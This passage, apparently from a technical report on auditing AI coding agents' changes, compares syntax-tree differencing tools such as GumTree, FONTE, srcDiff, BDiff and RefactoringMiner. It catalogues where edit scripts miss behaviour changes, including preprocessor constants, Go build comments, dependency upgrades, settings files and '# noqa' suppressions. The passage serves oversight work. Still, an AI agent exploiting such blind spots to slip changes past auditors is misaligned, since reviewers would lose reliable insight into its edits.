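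- **The operator is part of the whole expression's label.** OCaml's *diffast-langs-java*, the Java component of a differencing tool called Diff/AST, lists the operators among its labels. With labels like these, GumTree couldn't pair the old expression with the new one. It would have to insert a new expression, move both operands into it and delete the old one, which makes four actions.
- **The operator is in the tree, but a program can skip it.** Tree-sitter's *Basic Parsing* explains that its trees contain every token, even commas and brackets. Tokens that the grammar gives as plain text become anonymous nodes, and a program can choose to visit only the named ones. In Python code, the operator `*` is an anonymous node, so a program that skips such nodes sees no difference between the two versions.
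- **The operator is missing from the tree.** In 2020, a developer of a Ruby tool, osyo, in *`RubyVM::AbstractSyntaxTree.parse("struct.field += foo")` has no operator*, reported that Ruby's own tree for `struct.field += foo` left out the plus sign. The tool couldn't distinguish adding `foo` from subtracting it. The trees for `ary += foo` and `ary[0] += foo` did include the operator, so the fault affected only one form of assignment. The report is now closed.

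Parsers vary less in how they handle constants, since they generally keep the text of each constant. But a tool can still read only what its interface to the parser exposes. A 2024 patch for LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, let Python programs look up which operator an expression contains. Before that, a program using the same interface could identify a node as an operation on two values, but had to work out which operation from the source text.

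Rahman and colleagues built their structural count on tree-sitter. Their list of leaf-only changes includes names, values and formatting but not operators, so whether changing `*` to `+` counts as structural depends on whether their comparison includes anonymous nodes. It makes sense to try a shape-based count on a few operator edits before adopting it for auditing.

### Tree distance as a measure of importance

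An edit script can be long, so a reviewer may want to read the most important changes first. One way to rank them is by tree distance, the number of node edits between the two versions. Security patches are a good test of this ranking because a successful patch makes an important difference for at least some inputs.

Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, compared C and C++ functions before and after developers fixed a vulnerability in them. They measured tree similarity on about 1,088 pairs, leaving out functions with 350 nodes or more, and concentrated on the region that each patch changed:

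```
similarity = 1 − node edits / nodes in the larger region
```

The median was 0.93 and the mean 0.82, so in half of the patches the number of node edits was at most about 7% of the number of nodes in the region. These patches covered only the smaller functions, but they show that a security fix often barely changes the tree.

In one of these patches, a developer replaced a version check that called a function and tested for "at least" (`>=`) with one that read a field directly and tested for "equal to" (`==`). If the required version is 3, a `>=` test accepts versions 3, 4 and 5, while an `==` test accepts only 3. The two functions have 74 and 75 nodes, and Farhad and Dass count about ten node edits between them.

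The study reports a similarity of 0.91 for this patch when comparing only the changed region and 0.20 when comparing the whole trees, where its tool counted 60 edits. Tree distance is supposed to be the smallest number of edits that turns one tree into the other, so if ten are enough, 60 can't be right. The local score is also slightly off, since ten edits among 75 nodes would give 0.87. A reviewer who ranked changes by these scores could put the same patch near the top or near the bottom, depending on the method.

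Farhad and Dass also compared the functions using language models, which turn each function into a list of numbers that should reflect its meaning. With one of these models, CodeBERT, the vulnerable and fixed versions had an average similarity of 0.9988 out of 1, so this score would be even less useful for finding the change that mattered.

Farhad and Dass use similarity for a different purpose. They argue that if a patched function closely resembles the vulnerable one, it deserves another look because some risk may remain. At least one of three automatic code checkers flagged 61% of the functions that scored highest on the researchers' combined measure. But the warnings could concern something other than the original vulnerability, and such checkers raise false alarms. Farhad and Dass themselves point out that a minimal patch is often sufficient, so high similarity is consistent with both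 a precise repair and an inadequate one.

Other researchers have measured code and behaviour separately. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports one distance between a mutant's code and the original and another between their behaviours. *EnvTrace* (2025) used a simulation to test AI-written programs that control scientific instruments. Its scores for how well the programs worked didn't correlate with two common measures of how closely their code resembled a reference solution. Similarity was a better but still imperfect guide on simple tasks, and the mismatch was greatest for complicated sequences of actions. Some working programs got low similarity scores because they used different variable names or different but equivalent logic.

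Ranking changes by edit distance would be particularly unhelpful to an auditor when an agent's pull request mixes large refactorings with small corrections. The auditor could start with a long function that had only moved and reach a new discount rate last.

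## Whether identical trees mean identical behaviour, as the FONTE tool assumes

GumTree produces an empty edit script when a file's old and new trees are identical, for example because someone changed only the spacing. An auditor who reads the largest changes first will reach these empty scripts last, if at all. FONTE, a tool that searches a project's history for the origin of a bug, automatically discards commits that leave the relevant trees unchanged, on the assumption that they can't have changed the program's behaviour.

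### How FONTE searches for a bug's origin

When a test starts failing, developers want to know which commit introduced the bug, because the commit's author and purpose help them to fix it. They often use bisection, which runs the test on a version from the middle of the project's history, keeps the half in which the bug must have appeared, and repeats. Each step may require building an old version of the whole program. An, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories*, present FONTE as a quicker way to narrow the search. It works in three stages:

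1. FONTE records which statements the failing tests run, and keeps only the commits that changed the methods containing those statements.
2. For each of these commits, it takes the changed files that the failing tests use and compares their syntax trees from before and after the commit. If every pair of trees is identical, it discards the commit.
3. It scores the remaining commits and ranks them.

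The score depends on how suspicious each statement is. A statement ranks high if the failing tests run it and few passing tests do. With the settings that ranked commits best, the formula is:

```
score(c) = sum over statements e of (1 / rank(e)) × 0.9^depth(e, c)
```

Here `rank(e)` is the statement's place in the list of suspects, and `depth(e, c)` is the number of remaining commits that changed the same method after commit `c`. A statement ranked second adds 0.5 to the score of the latest commit to its method, 0.45 to the commit before it and 0.405 to the one before that. Older commits count for less because someone would probably have found their bugs already.

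An and colleagues tested FONTE on 206 real bugs from open-source Java projects. It put the right commit first for 32.0% of the bugs and in the top five for 68.9%, compared with 1.5% and 32.5% for a random order of the same commits. Using its scores to guide bisection saved an average of about six steps per bug. FONTE also put the right commit in the top five for 20 of 23 test failures in SAP HANA, a commercial system with over ten million lines of C and C++.

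The tree comparison contributed little to FONTE's good rankings. On average, 11.3% of a project's commits were left after the first stage and 11.0% after the second, so the comparison removed only about one in forty of the commits that reached it. FONTE would rank commits almost as well without it, so those rankings are weak evidence that identical trees mean identical behaviour.

### The claim that the filter is sound

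A filter is sound if every commit it marks as harmless is harmless. An and colleagues call theirs sound and write that a commit it identifies "is guaranteed to be semantic-preserving", meaning that it does not change the program's behaviour. They chose not to discard refactorings too, because refactoring detection tools make mistakes. They also accept that the filter misses some harmless commits, since programs with different trees can behave the same way.

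Before comparing two versions of a file, FONTE runs OpenRewrite, a tool that puts both into the same coding style. One commit to the Lang project, for instance, changed a version number in a comment and put braces around the single statement inside an `if`. The braces add a node to the tree, so the two trees match only after OpenRewrite has run.

The guarantee therefore also depends on the clean-up not changing behaviour. Suppose one of its rules replaced `name == "admin"` with `"admin".equals(name)`. In Java, `==` tests whether two pieces of text are the same object in memory, so it can be false even when they contain the same letters. If a commit fixed this mistake, the trees from before and after the commit would be identical once cleaned up, and FONTE would discard the commit.

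The filter kept the right commit for all 206 bugs when FONTE used Git's own history command, but this is a weaker test than it seems. The researchers had to identify many of the right commits by hand, and to save effort they began with bugs for which the filter had left ten or fewer candidates. If they looked only among those candidates, they couldn't have found a commit that the filter had wrongly removed. They also dropped one bug from an earlier dataset because its listed commit changed only licence comments. The listing was probably a mistake, but a real case of that kind would have contradicted the guarantee.

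### When an empty script is safe

A program's result depends on its source file, on its input and on everything else it uses, such as other source files, libraries, settings and the compiler. Suppose that the file affects the result only through its syntax tree:

```
result = run(tree, surroundings, input)
```

If the tree and the surroundings are the same before and after a commit, the result is the same for every input. An empty script therefore implies unchanged behaviour under two conditions:

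- The parser keeps everything in the file that can affect the program.
- Everything outside the file stays fixed.

FONTE nearly meets both when it searches a Java project for a bug in the source code. Java has no preprocessor, and its compiler ignores ordinary comments and layout. FONTE also checks every changed file that the failing tests use, so a commit that reformats one such file and alters the logic in another stays in the search.

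Files with identical trees can still behave differently. Adding a blank line to a Java file changes the line numbers in its error reports, which matters if another program reads them. Constants are a more serious problem because the Java compiler copies the value of a constant such as `static final int MAX = 10;` into every class that uses it. A test can therefore depend on `MAX` without running any code in the file that defines it. If a commit changes `MAX` to 5 and reformats a class that uses it, FONTE may compare only the reformatted class and discard the commit.

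An and colleagues acknowledge that FONTE isn't suited to bugs caused by configuration changes, because it assumes the fault is in the source code. A developer who suspects that FONTE wrongly discarded a commit can go back to ordinary bisection, since the test still fails. An auditor usually has no failing test to suggest that an empty edit script has missed a behaviour change.

### Text that the parser drops

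C programs contain preprocessor directives, which are instructions that the compiler carries out before it reads the rest of the code:

```c
#define LIMIT 10

int allowed(int n) { return n <= LIMIT; }
```

The directive replaces every `LIMIT` with 10. If a developer changes the 10 to 20, `allowed(15)` returns 1 (true) instead of 0 (false). A parser that discards directives builds the same tree for both versions, with the name `LIMIT` in the comparison, so the edit script is empty. Running the preprocessor before parsing would reveal the change, but the resulting tree would cover only one configuration of the program.

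Comments can matter too, because some tools read instructions from them. In Go, a comment at the top of a file can specify which systems the file is for. Suppose that a program has two files, starting with `main.go`:

```go
package main

import "fmt"

var greeting = "Hello"

func main() { fmt.Println(greeting) }
```

The other file, `extra.go`, replaces the greeting when the program starts:

```go
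//go:build linux

package main

func init() { greeting = "Hello from Linux" }
```

The program prints "Hello from Linux" when built on Linux. If a developer changes `linux` to `windows` in the comment, Go leaves `extra.go` out of the Linux build and the program prints "Hello". Go's standard parser omits comments from the tree unless the caller asks for them, so a differencing tool that uses the default would report no change.

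Other comments affect a project's checks but not how the program runs. In Python, adding `# noqa` to a line makes some style checkers ignore that line. An auditor would probably want to know that an agent had silenced a warning.

### Changes outside the file

An edit in one file can change the results of another file that nobody has touched. Here is a small Python file called `shipping.py`:

```python
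def shipping(weight):
    return 5 if weight <= 2 else 9
```

A second file, `checkout.py`, uses this function:

```python
from shipping import shipping

def total(price, weight):
    return price + shipping(weight)

print(total(20, 2))
```

A developer changes `<=` to `<` in `shipping.py`. The edit script for `checkout.py` is empty, and Git doesn't even list the file as changed. But `shipping(2)` now returns 9 instead of 5, so `checkout.py` prints 29 instead of 25. The results for lighter and heavier parcels stay the same:

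| Call | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `total(20, 1)` | 25 | 25 |
| `total(20, 2)` | 25 | 29 |
| `total(20, 3)` | 29 | 29 |

The commit as a whole has a non-empty script, for `shipping.py`. To find out whether the checkout has changed, an auditor must therefore look at the scripts for all the files the checkout depends on.

Some of those files may belong to other projects. js-wacz, a JavaScript tool for web archives, used a library called glob to find files. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, describe what happened when an automated service proposed moving the library from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The code contained these two lines:

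```js
import glob from 'glob'
for (const file of glob.sync(path)) {
```

The new version provides the function as `globSync`, so the old lines no longer work. The service had changed only the files that list the project's dependencies, so the edit script for the source code was empty. The code was nevertheless broken until a developer rewrote both lines.

Luo and colleagues collected 203 upgrades like this one. In each, the project's old source code failed the updated tests with the new version, and the developer's repair made them pass. The researchers gave these upgrades to coding agents in ten set-ups, the best of which used GPT-5.5 and completed 100. The agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others, so a file could have an empty edit script because the agent had failed to fix it.

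A missing function at least causes an error, but a new version can also return different results while the code still compiles, and the project's tests may not detect the change. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated upgrade that passed the company's checks, then failed after release and affected users.

A dependency can even change without a commit. Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, examined 387 pull requests in which agents had changed build files, the files that control how a program is put together. The most common quality problem the agents introduced, with 97 cases, was a version pattern such as `*` or `+`. Such a pattern lets a build pick up a new release of a library even though no file in the project has changed. To rule this out, an auditor needs a record of the exact versions in each build.

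Settings files cause the same problem. Suppose a program accepts an upload if `size <= settings["max_upload_mb"]`, and someone changes the setting from 10 to 100. The program now accepts a 50-megabyte file that it used to reject, but its source code is unchanged. A differencing tool with a parser for the settings file would record the new number. If the setting is instead an environment variable on a server, no file in the project changes.

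### How often agents touch build and configuration files

Agents regularly make such edits, although the figures depend on what researchers count. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, looked for changes to YAML files, a common format for settings, and to the subset of those files that control automated testing and release (CI/CD). Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, counted merged pull requests that changed infrastructure files, which include CI/CD files and the scripts that set up servers. *Agentic Much?* (2026) sorted the files in a random sample of Claude Code's commits. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, classified the same agent's pull requests by hand.

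| Source | Sample | Type of change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaleb | 33,596 pull requests | Any YAML file | 23.9% |
| Ghaleb | The same | CI/CD files in YAML | 7.1% |
| Soualhi and Suleiman | 21,855 and 2,570 merged pull requests | Infrastructure files | 8.9% and 9.8% |
| *Agentic Much?* | 790 commits | Configuration files | 25.6% |
| *Agentic Much?* | The same | Build files | 2.2% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 213 merged pull requests | Build configuration, including dependencies | 10.8% |

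Ghaleb's abstract gives a much lower figure for CI/CD files, 3.25%, but this is the share of file changes that were to YAML files of any kind. It is a poor guide to how many pull requests an auditor would have to check.

Humans make these changes too. Watanabe and colleagues found build changes in only 3.6% of human pull requests, but with CI/CD changes and general upkeep included, the totals were almost equal, at 20.7% for the agent and 21.2% for humans. In Soualhi and Suleiman's data, about 4.5% of agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure, compared with 3.3% of humans'. These mixed pull requests are the hardest to audit from edit scripts alone, because the scripts cover only part of the change but can look complete.

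In Soualhi and Suleiman's two matched samples, 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' mixed pull requests merged without a comment or review from anyone else, compared with 19.0% for humans.

Estimates for dependencies are harder to reconcile. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 agent pull requests, and classifies 45% of them as additions and 25.5% as version updates. Yet Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a new dependency. Either a few pull requests add many dependencies or the two studies count them differently.

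None of these studies measured how often the edits changed a program's behaviour. Ghammam and Almukhtar checked 100 of the build files in which their tool had found no quality problems, and most of the edits were simple, such as version updates. But a version update can break a program, as js-wacz shows.

### Keeping the full text with srcDiff

srcDiff, built by Decker and colleagues, avoids losing text by using a format that wraps tags around the original source code, leaving comments, spaces and preprocessor directives in place. A user can reconstruct either version of the file exactly from the output. With srcDiff, the change from `#define LIMIT 10` to `#define LIMIT 20` is visible.

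Whether GumTree keeps this text depends on its parser, so Decker and colleagues are too broad when they write that other syntax-based tools discard it. *BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which GumTree recorded an update to a multi-line comment. An auditor can check what a particular set-up keeps by editing one comment and one directive and running the tool.

Keeping the text doesn't make srcDiff slow. Decker and colleagues timed it on 1,307 pairs of Java files from the Jenkins project, then joined all the files into one large pair as a stress test:

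| Tool | Separate files (seconds) | One large pair (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| srcDiff | 82.2 | 104.3 |
| Difftastic | 86.2 | Failed |
| Diff/TS | 498.9 | Failed |
| ChangeDistiller | 527.2 | Failed |
| GumTree 3.0.0 | 1,140.0 | Failed |
| IJM | 1,317.8 | 3,046.2 |

This version of GumTree predates the switch to GumTree Simple, so the gap may now be smaller.

In the team's earlier user study, participants also ranked srcDiff as the most readable tool overall and the one they most preferred. Those who rated themselves as highly skilled with differencing tools ranked it the most accurate too. But participants were judging how well each tool presented a change, and the study didn't test whether they could tell that a change had altered the program's behaviour.

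srcDiff currently supports C, C++ and Java, so it can't help with the Go example. It also gives up the convenience that made empty scripts attractive. If a tool keeps every space, its result is empty only when the two files are identical, which Git can already establish by comparing their fingerprints. Reformatted files then go back on the auditor's reading list. A compromise would be to ignore ordinary comments and spacing but keep directives and any comment that a known tool obeys, though someone would have to maintain the list of such comments.

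### Files that don't parse

A file may be in a format that the tool has no parser for, or it may contain a syntax error. Agents often leave code half-finished between steps, so syntax errors are likely if an operator saves a version after every edit. Some parsers reject a file with a syntax error, while others skip the part they can't read and build a tree from the rest. Two versions that differ only in the skipped part then have identical trees. srcDiff accepts incomplete code.

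Lu and colleagues ran GumTree on 2,977 pairs of Python, Java and XML files with differing text. GumTree failed with an error on 69 XML pairs and reported no difference for 128 pairs. The researchers attribute the 128 to GumTree's inability to detect formatting changes, most of which are probably harmless. But an auditor can't learn anything about a change from an error. If a program that collects edit scripts stores an empty list in both cases, the auditor can't tell them apart, so the record needs a separate entry for files that GumTree couldn't compare.

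An auditor can compare those files as text instead. Lu and colleagues' tool, BDiff, works on any text file. It starts from Git's line diff and lists the possible pairings between old and new lines or blocks of lines. It then uses a standard matching algorithm to choose the pairings that give a short script. Unlike Git's diff, it can show that someone updated, split or merged lines, or moved or copied a whole block.

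The researchers made random edits to 3,000 files and checked whether BDiff could recover them. It identified 95.3% of the edits correctly and got the whole script right for 82.4% of the files. It was least accurate on block moves and copies, at about 83%. All the random edits were of types that BDiff is designed to detect, so it may do less well on real changes.

Ten raters also scored the output of six tools on real changes, using a scale from 1 to 6. BDiff averaged 5.73, Git's diff 4.61 and GumTree 4.09. Three of the five raters who were software engineers from industry found GumTree's results hard to understand. The raters found missing edits and wrong line numbers in scripts from two language models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, so having a model write the comparison was not a dependable substitute for a diff tool.

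BDiff would show the new upload limit as one updated line, whatever the format of the settings file. The auditor would still have to find out which programs read that line.

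## How RefactoringMiner corrects wrong matches and names refactorings

An edit script can contain every change to a file and still misrepresent what the programmer did. In *Generating Accurate and Compact Edit Scripts using Tree Differencing*, Frick, Grassauer and colleagues describe an extreme script that deletes every node of the old tree and inserts every node of the new one. This script always produces the right tree, but readers can't learn from it what changed, since it replaces every node even when the two files are identical.

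When GumTree pairs the wrong nodes, its edit script contains moves and updates that nobody made. RefactoringMiner, a tool for Java, avoids many of these errors by working out which refactorings the programmer made. It can also list each refactoring by name, which gives an auditor less to read.

### A wrong match in Alluxio

Alluxio is an open-source data storage system. Its method `allocateBlock` chooses a directory for a new block of data, and it used to contain the same loop twice. One copy handled requests that accept any storage tier, and the other handled requests for a particular tier. With shorter names, the code looked like this:

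```java
long most = blockSize;
if (anyTier) {
    for (Tier tier : tiers)
        for (Dir dir : tier.dirs())
            if (dir.free() >= most) { most = dir.free(); best = dir; }
} else if (oneTier) {
    for (Dir dir : chosenTier.dirs())
        if (dir.free() >= most) { most = dir.free(); best = dir; }
}
```

A developer put the loop into a new method, `getCandidateDirInTier`, and replaced both copies with calls to it:

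```java
Dir getCandidateDirInTier(Tier tier, long blockSize) {
    Dir best = null;
    long most = blockSize - 1;
    for (Dir dir : tier.dirs())
        if (dir.free() > most) { most = dir.free(); best = dir; }
    return best;
}
```

Programmers call this refactoring Extract Method. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024), who added syntax-tree differencing to RefactoringMiner, ran GumTree 3.0 with its original matching algorithm on the commit. GumTree correctly paired one of the old loops with the loop in the new method, but it paired the other with unrelated new code in `allocateBlock`.

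The developer had merged two copies of a loop into one, but a reader of the script would conclude that the developer had moved one loop and rewritten the other. RefactoringMiner paired both old loops with the new one.

### Four constraints behind such errors

Alikhanifard and Tsantalis trace these errors to four constraints on GumTree and similar tools. The Alluxio error comes from the rule that a node can match only one other node. Every node of the new loop has two counterparts in the old file, so GumTree must either leave one of them unmatched or match it to a different node.

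This situation is common when developers remove duplicate code, which was the purpose of a quarter of the 346,000 Extract Method refactorings studied in a master's thesis that Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite. With two copies, a tool that allows only one match per node can find at most half of the true pairs. In tests on code with several counterparts, GumTree and related tools found between 3% and 10% of the pairs, while RefactoringMiner found 98%.

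Matched nodes must also have the same label, but some labels are very broad. The Java parser these tools use gives the label `SimpleName` to the names of types, variables and methods. In a commit to Checkstyle, a style checker for Java, a developer replaced a loop with a chain of calls to Java's stream functions. GumTree matched a variable named `resource` with the name of the method `stream`. A variable can't turn into a method, so the match is false, and it makes it harder to see whether the new code does the same work as the loop.

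A third constraint is that GumTree compares one pair of files at a time. In a commit to the database Crate, two methods left a class for its superclass, and two others arrived from another class:

| Methods | What the developer did | What GumTree matched |
|---|---|---|
| `downstreamNodes` and `downstreamExecutionNodeId` | Moved them to another file | Paired them with the two new arrivals |
| `leftMergeNode` and `rightMergeNode` | Moved them in from another file | Paired them with the two that had left |

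Anyone reading the result would think that the developer had renamed two methods.

GumTree's algorithm is also independent of the programming language, so it does not use information such as method signatures and calls. In Buck, a build tool from Facebook, a developer moved almost the whole body of `getAllPaths` into a new method, `getAllPathsWork`, and made the old method call it. GumTree matched the old `getAllPaths` with `getAllPathsWork` because they shared the most code. This made it look as if the old method had been renamed and the remaining `getAllPaths` was new. The wrong mapping produces a shorter edit script than the right one because most of the code does not have to move.

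### How often the mappings are wrong

In *A Differential Testing Approach for Evaluating Abstract Syntax Tree Mapping Algorithms* (2021), Fan, Xia and colleagues automatically looked for errors in three algorithms: GumTree; MTDiff, which extends ChangeDistiller to find more moves; and IJM, the Java-specific version of GumTree that Frick and colleagues built.

Their method relies on cases where two algorithms match the same piece of code differently, since at least one of the matches is probably wrong. The researchers' program uses six measures of similarity to decide which. For example, it rejects a match between two statements with no words in common, and it gives priority to pairs of words from statements that already match.

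One disagreement came from ActiveMQ, a messaging system. A developer changed the declared type of a field and added a second field below it:

```java
// Before
private HashMap<...> portMapping = new HashMap<...>();

// After
private Map<...> portMapping = new HashMap<...>();
private Map<...> hostMapping = new HashMap<...>();
```

The natural description is that the first `HashMap` became `Map`. IJM matched those two words. GumTree instead matched the first `HashMap` with the one on the last line, so its script moved the type of `portMapping` into the code that creates `hostMapping`.

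Fan and colleagues ran the three algorithms on 263,165 file revisions from ten Java projects. A revision here is one file before and after one commit. The table gives the share of revisions with at least one inaccurate mapping, and its last column pools the study's counts for all ten projects:

| Algorithm | Range across the ten projects | All revisions together |
|---|---|---|
| GumTree | 20–29% | 25% |
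| MTDiff | 25–36% | 31% |
| IJM | 21–30% | 26% |

These figures are minimums because the program misses some errors. Twelve outside experts who judged 200 statements agreed with nearly every error the program reported, but it had found only 65% to 75% of the errors they found. However, one mismatched word is enough to put a revision in the table, so many of these scripts may be only slightly misleading. IJM mismatched about a fifth fewer statements than GumTree, but its errors affected slightly more revisions.

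Frick and colleagues judged individual actions and got much higher figures. In a random sample of 2,400 actions, they classed over 55% of GumTree's moves and updates as inaccurate, and over 81% of MTDiff's. Their standard was strict, since an action had to be comprehensible and helpful, and there had to be no simpler way to describe the change. Even so, an auditor should be more cautious about a move or an update than about an insertion, because moves and updates depend on GumTree having matched the right nodes.

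Fan and colleagues' program raised only two false alarms in the experts' sample, both from the same refactoring, in which a developer had moved part of a statement into its own variable. The researchers suggested adding a refactoring detector to their method. RefactoringMiner similarly uses refactoring detection in the matching itself.

### How RefactoringMiner guides the matching

RefactoringMiner takes all the Java files in a commit and pairs their contents in four phases:

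1. It pairs classes, fields and methods that have the same signature in both versions. A method's signature includes its name and the types of its parameters.
2. Inside each pair of classes, it compares the statements of the methods that are left. This reveals methods that a developer renamed, split, merged or gave different parameters.
3. It pairs the remaining classes according to the fields and methods they share, which reveals renamed and moved classes.
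4. It compares the methods that still have no partner across the whole commit, which reveals moves between files.

To compare two statements that differ, the tool doesn't use a similarity threshold. It swaps parts of one statement for parts of the other and accepts the pair only if the texts become identical. In the Buck commit, for instance, these two statements match once `workingDir` replaces `workingDir.get()`:

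```java
builder.put(workingDir.get(), compilationDirectory);  // old
builder.put(workingDir, compilationDirectory);        // new
```

The replacement also helps identify the refactoring. The new code in `getAllPaths` passes `workingDir.get()` to `getAllPathsWork` as the parameter `workingDir`, as expected after an Extract Method. If one name consistently replaces another throughout a class, the likely explanation is a rename.

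The Alluxio commit shows how a detected refactoring helps with the rest of the matching. RefactoringMiner pairs the old and new `allocateBlock` by their signatures. The two old loops then have no match in the new `allocateBlock`, which calls a new method where each loop used to be, so the tool looks for the missing statements in that method. It matches the new method's body twice, once for each call, and keeps the two sets of matches separate. For the call inside the loop over tiers, it considers only old statements from that loop, and for the call in the other branch, only old statements from that branch.

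The last step turns these pairs into a mapping between tree nodes. RefactoringMiner runs GumTree Simple inside each pair of statements, which leaves much less unrelated code to match by mistake. A match from a refactoring replaces any ordinary match it conflicts with. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis argue that the mechanics of a refactoring guarantee that its matches are correct. That holds only if the tool has identified the refactoring correctly. A false detection would overwrite a good match.

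Allowing several partners also makes auditing harder. RefactoringMiner needs new kinds of edit action to describe merged and duplicated code, and other differencing tools don't support them. To check a script by applying it to the old tree, an auditor needs software that can carry out those actions.

### Accuracy on bug fixes and refactorings

Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built a benchmark of correct mappings to test their tool against five others, including three versions of GumTree. The benchmark covers 800 bug fixes from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, and 188 refactoring commits, each of which changed one or two files.

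Precision is the share of a tool's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct matches that the tool found. The researchers left out code inside unchanged classes, methods and fields, which every tool matches perfectly. These are the results in percent for whole statements and declarations:

| Tool | Bug fixes: precision | Bug fixes: recall | Refactorings: precision | Refactorings: recall |
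|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefactoringMiner 3.0 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| GumTree 3.0, original algorithm | 99.2 | 98.4 | 91.5 | 74.1 |
| GumTree 3.0, Simple | 99.1 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 73.9 |
| GumTree 2.1.0 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 90.2 | 70.9 |
| IJM | 99.0 | 98.6 | 92.8 | 71.5 |
| MTDiff | 98.4 | 98.2 | 93.3 | 75.7 |

The choice of tool hardly matters for a small bug fix, but in refactoring commits, every tool except RefactoringMiner missed at least 24% of the correct matches. In those commits, GumTree Simple matched whole statements no better than the original algorithm.

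A few wrong matches can spoil an otherwise good script, so the researchers also counted the commits in which a tool got every match right, down to the parts of each statement. RefactoringMiner did best, with 70.2% of refactoring commits fully correct, compared with 8.5% for GumTree Simple and 4.8% for the original algorithm.

The benchmark and RefactoringMiner have the same authors. They inspected the output of all six tools, including their own, and added matches by hand where every tool had failed. About 3% of the cases were debatable, and when the two authors couldn't agree, members of their research group voted. They acknowledge they can't claim the benchmark is completely unbiased.

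Some of the criteria are also partly subjective. One is that a good diff should look clear and natural. Another is that when a developer has restructured a program's conditions, the diff should present the change as behaviour-preserving. This makes sense for interpreting a refactoring, but an auditor may want to know whether behaviour changed, and a mapping chosen on this basis can't show whether it did.

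Shared authorship probably doesn't explain the whole gap. RefactoringMiner 2.0, which is older than the benchmark and had no syntax-tree diff of its own, still reached 96.2% precision and 91.5% recall on the refactoring commits. But 99.5% may be too optimistic for unfamiliar code, particularly for pull requests that change dozens of files. The tool also makes more mistakes in test code, where many statements look alike. It can't match two text strings that differ slightly, so a corrected typo in a message may appear as a deletion and an insertion.

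The extra analysis makes RefactoringMiner slower. On refactoring commits, its median time was 4.8 times that of GumTree Simple, though RefactoringMiner took more than a second on only five of them.

### Refactorings in agents' commits

Errors in refactoring commits matter for auditing agents because agents refactor often. For *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 14,998 agent commits that changed Java code in 1,613 open-source projects. OpenAI Codex made 89.3% of the commits, so the results mainly describe one agent.

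The researchers ran RefactoringMiner 3.0.11 on every commit and found 51,412 refactorings in 5,789 of them, an average of about nine for each of those commits. The study reports that the detector is 99.5% accurate, but that figure also comes from the tool's developers.

Refactoring counted as an explicit aim in 3,907 commits, or 26.1% of the total, because each contained a detected refactoring and had a message that matched a list of keywords. The list includes words as general as "fix", "add" and "change", so 26.1% is probably too high. When the researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify the purpose of these commits, it labelled 11.4% of them as bug fixing.

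The other 18,801 refactorings, or 36.6%, were in commits whose messages matched none of the keywords. The study's counts imply that they came from 1,882 commits, an average of ten each, although a few very large commits may have raised the average. An auditor who searched for refactorings using these keywords would miss more than a third of them.

No single type of refactoring dominates. In the commits with an explicit aim, the most common types were these:

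| Refactoring | Share | What an ordinary edit script might show |
|---|---|---|
| Rename Variable | 7.6% | An update at the declaration and at every use |
| Change Variable Type | 6.8% | A changed type at the declaration |
| Move Class | 5.3% | Code gone from one file, new code in another and changed imports elsewhere |
| Rename Attribute (a field of a class) | 5.3% | Updates wherever the code uses the field |
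| Rename Parameter | 4.9% | Updates throughout one method |
| Change Attribute Type | 4.6% | A changed type at the field's declaration |
| Rename Method | 4.3% | An update at the declaration and at every call |
| Change Parameter Type | 3.6% | A changed type in the method's signature |
| Extract Method | 3.0% | A new method, a call to it and many moves |

The four kinds of rename add up to 22.1%, and the three kinds of type change add up to 15.0%. The Move Class figure depends heavily on a few large reorganisations, because five commits contain 32% of the cases.

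Agents and humans refactor in broadly similar ways. Refactorings that affect only the signatures of classes, methods and fields made up 52.4% of the agents' total and 54.9% of the humans' total in an earlier study. The clearest difference was in Rename Variable, which made up 7.6% of the agents' refactorings and 3.3% of the humans'.

### How names shorten an audit record

Each entry in such a list can stand for many edit actions. If an agent renames a variable that appears in twenty places, GumTree's script can contain twenty updates, while RefactoringMiner reports one Rename Variable with the old and new names. The saving is larger when a change affects several files. In a commit to OkHttp, a networking library, a developer moved five types to another package and renamed two of them. Every file that imported those types needed new import lines, and alphabetical sorting changed the order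 of the lines. RefactoringMiner still matched the old and new imports, so a record could group the import changes under the moves and renames that caused them.

Names also make the remaining edits easier to see. Suppose that an agent makes the earlier change to the discount function in Java, renaming `x` to `discounted` and changing 0.9 to 0.8. Instead of three similar updates, a record that groups edits by refactoring could have two entries:

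- Rename Variable: `x` to `discounted`
- Update: `0.9` to `0.8`

The edit that changes the price is now on a line of its own.

However, a record that kept only the names would lose information. For Alluxio, it would contain two Extract Method entries, one for each copy of the loop, but it would omit the developer's change from `>=` to `>` inside the loop. If two directories in a tier tie for the most free space, the old loop chose the last of them and the new one chooses the first. This may not matter to anyone who uses Alluxio.

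The refactoring's name therefore works best as a heading, with the edit actions listed beneath it. Any actions that the refactoring doesn't account for should be marked separately. Type changes need the same treatment because they can alter behaviour. In Java, changing a variable from `int` to `double` can change the result of 7 / 2 from 3 to 3.5, and RefactoringMiner would still report the edit as Change Variable Type.

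Horikawa and colleagues recommend that developers tell agents not to refactor beyond the task and require any clean-up to go into a separate commit. When an agent has to mix refactoring with other changes, they suggest that the review tool group behaviour-changing edits separately from the refactoring. RefactoringMiner could do a first pass of this sorting for Java projects, but the choice of detectors is poorer for other languages. Horikawa and colleagues limited their study to Java partly because RefactoringMiner recognises 103 types of refactoring there, far more than RefDiff, the multi-language alternative they considered.

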